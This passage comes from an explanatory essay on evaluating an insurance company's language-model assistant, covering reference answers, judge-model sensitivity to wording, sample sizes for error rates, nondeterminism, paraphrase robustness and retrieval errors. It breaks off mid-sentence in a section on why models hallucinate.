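The most direct substitute is a reference answer. An underwriter writes down the right answer to each test question before anyone sees the assistant's reply, as aviation testers record the expected result before running a test. For the burst pipe, the underwriter might record "not covered", the 30-day clause that decides it, and any limit or excess. At ten minutes a question, 300 reference answers would take 50 hours, and some would go out of date whenever the policy changed. The insurer could also make the assistant return the same fields alongside its prose, so an ordinary program could compare them with the reference answer. Someone would still have to check that the prose agrees with the fields, because policyholders read the prose.

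A rubric, which lists what an answer must and must not contain, works better for questions with several acceptable answers. Here the answer must mention the 30-day limit and must not promise payment, and it may suggest calling the claims team. Graders still need judgement, but much less than if the insurer asked them whether the answer was "good".

Testers can sometimes do without the right answer by using a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should relate when the inputs change in a known way. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates $e^x$. Even a tester who does not know the value of $e^{0.3}$ knows that

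$$e^{0.3} \times e^{-0.3} = 1$$

and can check whether the program's two outputs multiply to 1. For the assistant, shortening the holiday from five weeks to three should change the answer from no to yes, and changing the policyholder's name should leave it alone. A program can generate hundreds of such pairs from a few questions. The weakness is that two wrong answers can satisfy a relation. If the assistant ignored the exclusion entirely, it would treat both names alike and pass the name test.

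The assistant's answers also vary from run to run, so a single pair is weak evidence. Barr and colleagues describe statistical metamorphic testing, which uses statistical analysis to check relations between outputs. The insurer could ask each version of the holiday question 50 times and compare how often the answers include a promise of payment.

When no automatic oracle is adequate, people have to judge the test results. Barr and colleagues discuss reducing this work by giving people fewer cases, or cases that are easier to understand. In one study they cite, people judged readable test inputs faster and more accurately than arbitrary strings. The insurer has an advantage here because an underwriter can understand real policyholders' questions but may not understand invented ones. The insurer should also keep graders from knowing which version of the assistant wrote an answer, since they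 may be more lenient with the version they hope will pass.

### Judge models

Human grading is slow, so many teams use a language model, called a judge model, to grade another system's outputs. The judge receives the question, the answer and grading instructions, and sometimes a reference answer or the source documents. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), a study from the freelance marketplace Upwork, tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of the grading instructions.

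In the study, a language model wrote four paraphrases of each existing set of instructions. For example, judges were asked whether a response was "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. Human raters scored the paraphrases on whether they required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. Five models then served as judges on 12 datasets, with the temperature set close to zero. Counting every wording, the study covered 825 combinations.

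The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means identical verdicts and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Repeated runs with the same wording scored 0.89. Across the paraphrases, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the averages in its main table. Ten human annotators working from the same paraphrases scored 0.80, so the drop is large whichever figure is right.

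The results were better for the tasks closest to the insurer's. When judges decided whether the supplied evidence supported an answer, average agreement was 0.69, and one model reached 0.90. For correctness against a reference answer, agreement averaged 0.47 but ranged from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the model. The insurer therefore has good reason to try several judges before choosing one. Most of the judges in the study are also older than the models the insurer could buy now. Subasic and colleagues checked a newer model, GPT-5.1, but they compared its scores with GPT-4o's, which is weak evidence of whether the newer model is less sensitive to wording.

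Rewording could change which system ranked first. When the judges ranked four models on the correctness of their answers to reading-comprehension questions, rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. In one test of dialogue quality, the rankings never changed.

Yes-or-no verdicts looked more stable, since the original wording matched the majority of the five in 94.7% of cases. That figure offers the insurer little reassurance, because a judge that passed every answer would score 100% on this measure without catching any errors. And if only 1% of answers are wrong, the 5.3% disagreement rate is about five times the error rate.

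Subasic and colleagues suggest grading each answer under all five wordings and keeping a verdict only when more than half of the wordings produce it. On one dataset, this gave a correlation of 0.63 with human scores, compared with 0.54 for averaging the five verdicts. On another, the figures were 0.55 and 0.54. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out hard cases, because more than half of the wordings agreed in only about 59% of the cases graded on a scale. The researchers also did not test whether asking five times with the same wording would have helped as much. Still, the method identifies answers for which no verdict gets a majority, and the insurer could send those to an underwriter.

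The insurer should record the judge's model name and full instructions along with the assistant's. Otherwise, if the score worsens between March and June, nobody will know whether the assistant or the judge changed.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the insurer's judge catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In a week when the assistant misstates the cover in exactly 1% of its 10,000 answers, the judge produces these results:

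| Answer | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates the cover | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| States it correctly | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge's flags give an error rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and only 90 of its 288 flags (31%) are correct. The judge seems accurate on both good and bad answers, but good answers outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. Even though it wrongly flags only a small share of the good answers, they outnumber the bad answers it catches.

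If the insurer knows how often the judge makes each mistake, it can work backwards. Let $q$ be the share of answers that the judge flags, $s$ the share of wrong answers it catches, $f$ the share of good answers it wrongly flags, and $e$ the true error rate. Then

$$q = se + f(1-e) \quad\text{and so}\quad e = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With the figures above, this gives $(0.0288 - 0.02)/(0.90 - 0.02)$, or 1%.

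The formula is exact, but it is very sensitive to $f$. If the judge flags 2.5% of good answers, the same 2.88% implies a true rate of only 0.4%. If it flags 1.5%, the true rate is 1.6%, and the assistant fails its requirement. To measure $f$ to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 3,000 good answers, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

Having people check every flag is usually better. An underwriter who looked at the 288 flags would find the 90 real errors and discard the rest. Dividing 90 by the catch rate of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 errors, which no longer depends on $f$. It still depends on the catch rate, which is hard to measure because wrong answers are rare. With a 1% error rate, people would have to read about 10,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. Testers can instead plant errors, for instance by changing "not covered" to "covered"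 in good answers. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, so the catch rate measured this way is probably too high.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The judge's repeated runs did not agree perfectly, even with unchanged instructions and almost no random sampling. The assistant's output also varies between runs, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to rounding.

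Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact total of 1,253.4 does not fit. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The insurer's answer can depend on how busy the supplier is at that moment. The supplier's server groups requests from many customers, and the size of the group affects how the server divides up the additions in its calculations. Another common explanation is that graphics chips work on many sums at once and add the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines found that this is not the main cause, because a typical server returns identical results when it receives an identical batch of requests.

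Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

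The insurer could accept that trade-off if it ran the model itself, but otherwise it has to rely on the supplier to do so. Hosted services can vary for other reasons too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities it assigned to the next token kept fluctuating. They note that successive requests may go to different chips.

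Exact-match regression tests, which report a failure whenever a new answer differs from a saved, approved one, do not work under these conditions. No version of the Feynman answer appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so a test against any one of them would have failed at least 92% of the time, although nobody had changed the model. Many of those failures would be harmless. For example, an answer that says "New York City" instead of "Queens" is still correct. Short answers match more often, but the insurer still needs to compare the substance of an answer, such as whether the policy pays and up to what limit. Making the model fully repeatable would make failures easier to investigate, but it would not make the answers correct.

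### How many questions to ask

Suppose for now that the insurer can grade every answer correctly. If the assistant's true error rate is $p$, the probability that it answers $n$ independent questions without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. The insurer wants this probability to be small whenever the assistant breaks its requirement, so it chooses a limit $\alpha$, often 5%, and solves

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

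The inequality changes direction because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For a 1% error rate,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

so the insurer needs 299 questions with no wrong answers. For a 0.1% error rate it needs 2,995. A handy approximation is three divided by the error rate.

Testers call this 95% confidence, meaning that an assistant with an error rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The chance that a passing assistant meets the requirement can be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how likely the assistant was to meet the requirement before the test.

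The insurer should accept a lower error rate in the test than the requirement allows. If it asked 300 questions and accepted up to three wrong answers (1%), an assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% would pass about a third of the time.

A failure-free test has the opposite drawback of rejecting many assistants that meet the requirement. The insurer can make this less likely by asking more questions and allowing some errors. Each row of this table gives the same 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%:

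| Wrong answers allowed | Questions needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% | 13% |
| 10 | 1,693 | Over 99% | 77% | 21% |

If the assistant's true rate is the 0.8% the insurer found in March, it meets the requirement but will probably fail all three tests. A test would need around 14,000 questions to give it an 80% chance of passing. At three minutes an answer, that is 700 hours of grading, compared with 15 hours for 299 questions. Improving the assistant may take less work than proving that it only just meets the requirement.

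The insurer also has to choose the test before seeing the results. If it keeps adjusting the assistant and retesting it on 299 new questions, an assistant whose error rate stays at 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reusing the old questions is worse, because the developers may have fixed only those answers.

These numbers assume a judge that makes no mistakes. With a false-flag rate of 2%, the judge would flag about six of 299 perfect answers, and a flawless assistant would get through without a flag only about once in 400 attempts. Even if people clear the false flags, the errors the judge misses increase the number of questions needed, from 299 to 332 if it catches 90% of errors and to 498 if it catches 60%.

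### Which questions count

The formula assumes that the test questions are independent and representative of what policyholders will ask. The simplest way to get such a sample is to draw questions at random from the logs. Before launch, the insurer could use call-centre records instead, although people may ask different things by phone than in writing.

A sample with the wrong mix of questions can badly distort the measured error rate. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of questions about empty homes wrong but only 0.5% of the rest, and 2% of real questions are about empty homes. The overall error rate is then 0.69%, which meets the requirement. A tester who favoured difficult questions and made 20% of the sample about empty homes would measure 2.4%, while one who left out empty homes would measure 0.5%. Difficult questions are still worth testing, but the insurer should either report them separately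 or weight them by how often policyholders ask them. The mix can also change with the seasons, since more pipes burst in winter.

Running the same question many times is a poor substitute for asking different questions. If the search step never finds the paragraph on empty homes, 30 runs will probably give the same wrong answer 30 times. When a test runs each of $k$ questions $m$ times, a common approximation for the number of independent answers it is worth is

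$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how closely errors cluster by question. It is 0 if errors fall randomly across all runs, and 1 if the assistant always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. With 100 questions, 30 runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 194 independent ones, which is too few for even the 1% test. Several questions from one conversation, or several rewordings of one question, also give less information than the same number of independent questions.

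Repeated runs are useful for studying a single question. If the assistant wrongly promises cover for the burst pipe in 3% of its answers, a tester needs 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. One correct answer is weak evidence that a developer has fixed the mistake.

### The limits of testing for reliability

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. To support a claim of fewer than one misstatement in a million answers, the insurer would need about three million answers without a misstatement. At 10,000 questions a week, that would take almost six years, and someone would have to grade every answer.

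The same arithmetic applies to all software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed once would take an average of 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it.

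Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which developers fix each fault they find and use the falling failure rate to predict future reliability. For one experimental program with ten inputs a second, the trend suggested that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Such a forecast would be even harder to trust for the assistant, because a new system prompt that corrects one answer may make others worse.

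Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that engineers can justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the same difficulty in systems that need ultra-high dependability. It also notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to show that way.

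A long run of successes tells testers less about the future than they might expect. Suppose a tester starts out treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees $n$ correct answers in a row. The probability that the next $n$ answers will also all be correct is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1}$$

which is only slightly more than one half. After 299 correct answers, the chance of another 299 without a mistake is about even.

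Aviation handles this limit by relying heavily on evidence other than test results, such as reviews, tracing and structural coverage. A 1% requirement is modest enough for the insurer to check by testing alone. If the insurer gave the assistant a task where one error in a million was too many, testing could not provide enough evidence in a reasonable time, and tracing and coverage reveal little about learned weights.

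## Testing the same question in different wordings and contexts

So far, the insurer has put each question to the assistant once, in one wording. Policyholders will use many others. One may write "Does my policy cover a burst pipe if I was away for five weeks?", another "pipe burst while on hols 5 wks, covered??", and a third may mention the holiday only in a later message. The test result applies to all three only if the assistant's answer does not depend much on how they ask.

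### Why rewordings are not interchangeable

Testers of ordinary software group inputs that the software should handle the same way and try one or two from each group, a method called equivalence partitioning. For example, the premium test at age 40 stood for all drivers aged 26 to 69. The method works if every input in a group follows the same rule and runs through the same code.

Each wording of a question becomes a different series of tokens, so a language model calculates different probabilities for the next token. It has no branch of code that handles all questions about empty homes. Training tends to make sentences with the same meaning produce similar answers, but does not guarantee it. A new wording can also change which passages the search step finds before the model runs.

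It can even be unclear whether two wordings have the same right answer. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) points out that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub. Insurance questions often contain similar ambiguities. An "empty" home may have no people in it or no furniture, and a policy may treat the two differently. "Away for about a month" could be under or over the 30-day limit. A series of rewordings, each very close to the one before, can therefore end in a question with a different answer.

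Three sources of variation need separate treatment, because different people control them:

| Source | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User's wording | "Burst pipe" or "brust pipe" | The policyholder |
| Instructions and formatting | A comma or a new line between passages | The insurer, apart from anything the supplier adds |
| Surrounding context | Retrieved passages, their order and earlier messages | The insurer's search software and the policyholder together |

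### Instructions and formatting

The largest reported effects come from formatting. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that a model's score on the same task could differ by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study by Mizrahi and colleagues, which covered 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million test instances. In that study, paraphrasing the prompt changed how the models ranked.

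Test prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separated these examples. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap in score between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger model was not reliably less sensitive to the separator. On a test of common sense, the gap was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

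GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". Its average across all 30 separators was 69.3%, so the worst separator was far from typical. Telling Qwen which separator to expect raised its score by 14.2 points.

The insurer can choose one separator and keep it, so it does not need to test 30. The configuration record should include the format, and a developer who later tidies up the prompt should not assume that the old test result still holds.

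### Whether the grading causes the differences

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. Many benchmarks use a program that searches for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer: B", and may reject a correct answer in another form. Others use likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of grading a written answer. Both methods may record an error when a new prompt changes only how the model expresses its answer.

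Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared methods such as likelihood scoring with grading by a judge model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 with the judge. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates was 0.30 with likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

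This stability is unlikely to come from a lenient judge accepting almost any answer. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. People also graded 600 answers from each benchmark, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's.

In the human grading, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The rest were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, only 52% got the same verdict under every template. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is a fair conclusion about average scores but not about individual questions.

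Their study also varied the instructions around each question rather than the question itself, so it provides little evidence about how policyholders' wording affects the answer. The studies that found the widest spreads mostly concern instructions and formatting too, and the way answers were graded may have inflated some of their results.

The insurer can run a small experiment to find out whether differences in its own assistant's answers come from the wording, run-to-run variation or the automatic grader. It asks 100 questions in five wordings each, then asks the original wording of each question five more times, and has people grade all 1,000 answers. If the automatic grader reports differences that people do not, those differences are grading errors. If answers to the same wording disagree as often as answers to different wordings, the cause is ordinary run-to-run variation. Any extra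 disagreement between different wordings comes from the wording. At three minutes an answer, the grading takes 50 hours.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, made a similar comparison. When a system extracted small flaws from papers twice with the same prompt, the two lists overlapped by 0.683 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt was paraphrased, the new list overlapped with the original by 0.751. Without the repeat run, a reader could easily have attributed the differences to the new wording.

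### The user's wording

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models answer about 300 questions from each of ARC's two sets, first as written and then reworded. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the reworded questions. But another small model wrote the paraphrases, and the automatic checks covered their length and whether they differed from the original, not whether they kept its meaning. Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases added or dropped information, and thinks the rigid answer format caused some of the errors.

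The evidence in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) is weaker than its conclusions. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions for each type of change. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when Alkaeed changed the sentence structure, a difference of around five questions. Alkaeed calls such unpredictability unacceptable in medicine, but all the models are old, and one of the example synonym changes replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", which is not a synonym.

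In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep each question's meaning the same and let models answer freely, so rigid answer matching is less likely to explain the changes in verdict they found. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points across paraphrases, which fits the results of Hua and colleagues, but the verdicts on individual questions changed much more often. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of one factual set correctly in the original wording and 38.4% when judged by the most common verdict across wordings. Those two verdicts differed on 13.9% of the questions, but gains on some cancelled out losses on others. Across all the wordings, 29.7% of the questions received at least two different verdicts.

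Some of those changes are less serious than they seem, because "not attempted" and "incorrect" counted as different verdicts. Faghih and colleagues also used deterministic settings to rule out chance, but those settings do not fully rule it out for hosted models. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally steadier, though neither group was fully consistent.

There is some evidence on frontier models from the past year or so. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy from the most damaging change of each kind:

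| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | 9.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Paraphrasing | 5.7 points | 0.4 points |

Romanou and colleagues asked every question once per condition, so these losses include some run-to-run variation. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Having Claude reason step by step made it more accurate overall, but reduced its loss under the worst word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

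The effect was larger on logic puzzles. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the statements in a puzzle about who stands in front of whom changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the statements as well lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. Adding irrelevant statements barely changed GPT-5-mini's average, but it turned 14.8% of the answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

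*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' choices about what to attend to first under 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts, and found no reliable change. In creative work, rewording can still affect the newest models' responses. In *AlienBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's average novelty score for invented creatures ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across six wordings. This result has little bearing on whether an answer about insurance is correct, and one rewording changed the task by adding the idea that the creature had evolved.

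*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026), which is closer to the insurer's problem, tested whether small open models that turn plain-language requests into formal service targets would reject invalid requests. Rewording lowered the rejection rate in 15 of 16 set-ups, by up to 18.8 points. If the assistant has a similar weakness, it will answer some wordings of the burst-pipe question with a promise of payment instead of the correct "no".

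Most of these studies used paraphrases written by a language model, which may be easier to answer than what people type. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases may standardise the language. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to rewrite 600 questions for systems that search documents before answering. The human rewrites were much shorter than the models'. On one set of questions that needed several searches, the accuracy of the model QwQ-32B fell from 59.2% to 43.4% with human rewrites, and to 45.8% with spelling errors.

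Part of that fall may come from changes in meaning. One original question asks which of two films had the director who was born earlier, but the human rewrite asks who was born first. The right answer is then a person instead of a film, but the study's accuracy measure still checks for the original reference answer in the text.

Wording can also cause errors in the search step alone. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) tested an assistant that finds repair procedures in industrial manuals. When engineers' questions used synonyms or different verbs, the right passage appeared among the top four results only 19% of the time, less than half the rate for questions that used the manual's terms. Policyholders are unlikely to use policy terms such as "unoccupied" or "escape of water", so the insurer should check the retrieved passages as well as the final answers.

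### The surrounding context

Even when the user's wording is fixed, the model's input varies with what the search returns and what the policyholder wrote earlier. Researchers disagree about how much the length of that input alone matters. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, added irrelevant text between the information a model needed and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the original material exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell even when the researchers masked the added text, so that the model couldn't see it but the information and the question stayed just as far apart.

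Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames conflicting information instead. A language model gives each part of its input a share of its attention, a weight that determines how much that part affects the next step. The model scores each part for relevance, and the passage with the right answer receives this share:

$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Here $r$ is that passage's score, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores of everything else in the input. If $e^{r}$ is 100 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens contribute 0.01 each, the passage gets 91% of the attention. Adding one rival passage that also contributes 100 cuts that share to 48%.

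Liu tested how well five small models could find a four-digit code in a long text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the right one, some giving a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Masking the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower it, so masking is a poor way to measure the effect of length.

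This weakens one of Du and colleagues' experiments, but not all of them. Liu also found that blank space lowered a small model's score on exam questions, from 59.1% to 36.0%. Length may therefore matter for reasoning, while conflicting information matters more for looking up a fact. Liu tested models that are tiny by current standards on an artificial task, but the insurer could have a similar problem. If last year's policy had a 60-day limit and is still in the search index, the model may receive both the old limit and the current one. Removing old versions is easy, and testers can add an outdated clause to see whether the answer changes.

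The order of documents can also affect performance. *BERAG* (2026) moved the right document around a list of 20 for the same 256 questions about images, and found that Qwen3-VL did best when that document was among the first four. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models performed 39% worse on average when users revealed a task over several messages instead of one. The models often made an early assumption and then relied on it. A test for this could have a policyholder ask whether the policy covers burst pipes, hear yes, and then mention five weeks abroad.

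### A test procedure

The insurer can build a wording test from the questions it already has.

1. **Collect real phrasings.** An underwriter groups logged questions by the clause that decides them, and keeps the slang, spelling mistakes and missing details.
2. **Fill the gaps.** A language model writes extra versions in fixed styles, such as formal, very short, misspelt and buried in a longer story. It should come from a different family than the assistant's model, because, as *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) warns, a model may have an advantage on paraphrases it wrote itself.
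3. **Check the meaning.** Each version must have the same right answer under the same clause. Versions that fail this check can become separate questions.
4. **Run the test.** The assistant answers every version with the same documents and settings. Testers also repeat the original wording to measure run-to-run variation, then vary the context separately.
5. **Report three results.** These are the average error rate, the spread between styles, and the share of questions that fail under at least one wording.

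Checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning needs more care than most studies give it. Faghih and colleagues rejected paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, had a judge model compare the two questions, and used a second program to check that each implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement was still only 92–98%, depending on the dataset. If 2% of 1,200 paraphrases had a different right answer, 24 would be faulty, which is more than the 15 errors that a 1% error rate allows in 1,500 answers. An underwriter should therefore check at least every paraphrase that seems to produce a wrong answer, and a sample of the rest.

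Suppose the insurer asks 300 questions in five wordings each and gets 15 wrong answers. The same total can arise in very different ways:

| Result | 3 questions wrong in every wording | 15 questions wrong in one wording each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,500 | 15 (1%) | 15 (1%) |
| Questions that fail under any wording | 3 (1%) | 15 (5%) |
| Share of the variance within questions | 0% | 81% |
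| Highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence | About 2.6% | About 1.5% |

The variance figures use the method of Romanou and colleagues, who split the variation in correctness into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance from differences between questions, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance from differences between wordings of the same question. The total variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ in both cases. With 15 scattered errors, each affected question has a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ across its wordings. The average over all 300 questions is 0.008, or 81% of the total.

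Three questions that always fail probably have a specific cause, such as a missing passage or an ambiguous clause. The scattered errors alone do not show that wording was responsible, because 15 errors spread at random over the 1,500 answers would all land on different questions about three times in four. The insurer can run each failed wording another 20 times. If it fails nearly every time, the wording is the problem, but if it never fails again, the first failure was probably chance.

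Comparing error rates between styles is also useful, because an overall average can hide a weakness in one of them. The 15 scattered errors might include three from each style, or all 15 might come from misspelt questions, which would be an error rate of 5% in that style. If 10% of policyholders' questions contain misspellings and the assistant gets 5% of those wrong but only 0.5% of the others, its overall error rate is 0.95%. That meets the requirement, but people who misspell their questions are ten times as likely to receive a wrong answer.

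The insurer's requirement limits the share of wrong answers, so it doesn't distinguish between the two patterns in the table. Both have the same measured error rate, and neither shows that the true rate is below 1%. The insurer could also require, for example, that no more than 3% of questions fail in at least one of five wordings. It has to state the number of wordings because each extra wording gives a question another chance to fail. If every wording failed independently 1% of the time, 4.9% of questions would fail at least once in five wordings, and 18.2% would in 20.

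Reading all 1,500 answers would take 75 hours, compared with 15 hours for one wording. If the assistant also returns its decision, limit and excess as separate fields, a program can compare them across the five wordings. People then need to read one answer from each set whose fields agree, all five from each set whose fields differ, and a sample to check that the prose matches the fields. With four contexts, testing every combination of wording and context would produce 6,000 answers to the 300 questions. A random sample of combinations is more practical, and worth including because the effects of changes can compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes at once to a small Qwen model, some pairs lowered its accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change alone.

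Fixes for wording problems need the same testing before anyone relies on them. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question before answering it, and report an improvement in six of seven models, which gave more correct answers. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. An insurer that would rather have the assistant say "please call us" than misstate the cover would be worse off with this change.

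## Finding wrong answers that look right

In the tests so far, an underwriter had already decided the right answer to every question. Policyholders' questions will have no such answers to check against, so the insurer will need another way to notice the assistant's mistakes.

Many faults in ordinary software produce a detectable error, and the teams that run it rely heavily on this. A program crashes, a server returns an error code or a file arrives in the wrong format, and monitoring software alerts an engineer. If the premium calculator looks up a postcode missing from its tariff, the lookup fails and the log records it. Ordinary software can also give wrong answers without producing an error, as the payroll program did when it applied last year's tax rule.

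A language model has no equivalent of a failed lookup. If it lacks the fact it needs, the probabilities may spread over more tokens, but the sampler still picks one, and the model continues with text that fits that choice. The result can be a hallucination, a fluent and plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the sources given to the model. Badagi and colleagues note that standard monitoring records such a response as a success.

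At a 1% error rate, the insurer's log for one week records 10,000 responses as successful, including 100 that misstate the cover. Some of these errors will come to light when the insurer refuses a claim that the assistant had wrongly said it would pay. But a policyholder who is wrongly told that a loss is excluded may never claim. Complaints therefore undercount the errors, probably most of all when the assistant denies cover that exists.

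### Errors of fact, faithfulness and retrieval

Three different faults can lead the assistant to promise payment for the pipe that burst during a five-week holiday:

| Error | Passages the search returns | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Burst pipes and empty homes | "You are covered, because the law makes insurers cover homes left empty for 60 days" (no such law exists) |
| Unfaithfulness to the source | Burst pipes and empty homes | "You are covered, because your policy allows 60 days" (the passage says 30) |
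| Retrieval | Burst pipes only | "You are covered, because your policy pays for burst pipes" |

The policyholder gets the same wrong advice each time, but the errors need different fixes. A stricter system prompt might stop the assistant from bringing in outside law, but it would not fix the retrieval error, because there the answer already agrees with every passage the model received.

Badagi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the search and the model separately. The insurer can do this with little extra work, because its reference answers already record the clause that decides each test question. A program can check whether the search returned that clause before anyone reads the answer. The check also catches answers that are right by luck. For example, the search might miss the paragraph on empty homes, and the assistant might still correctly say "not covered", perhaps because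 most policies have such an exclusion. The assistant may then get the next question wrong.

### Why training on true statements still produces false ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known theory of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

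Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose that text contains no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues show that the model should still generate some, by comparing two tasks. One is to write a valid statement, and the other is to classify a given statement as valid or not. They prove that

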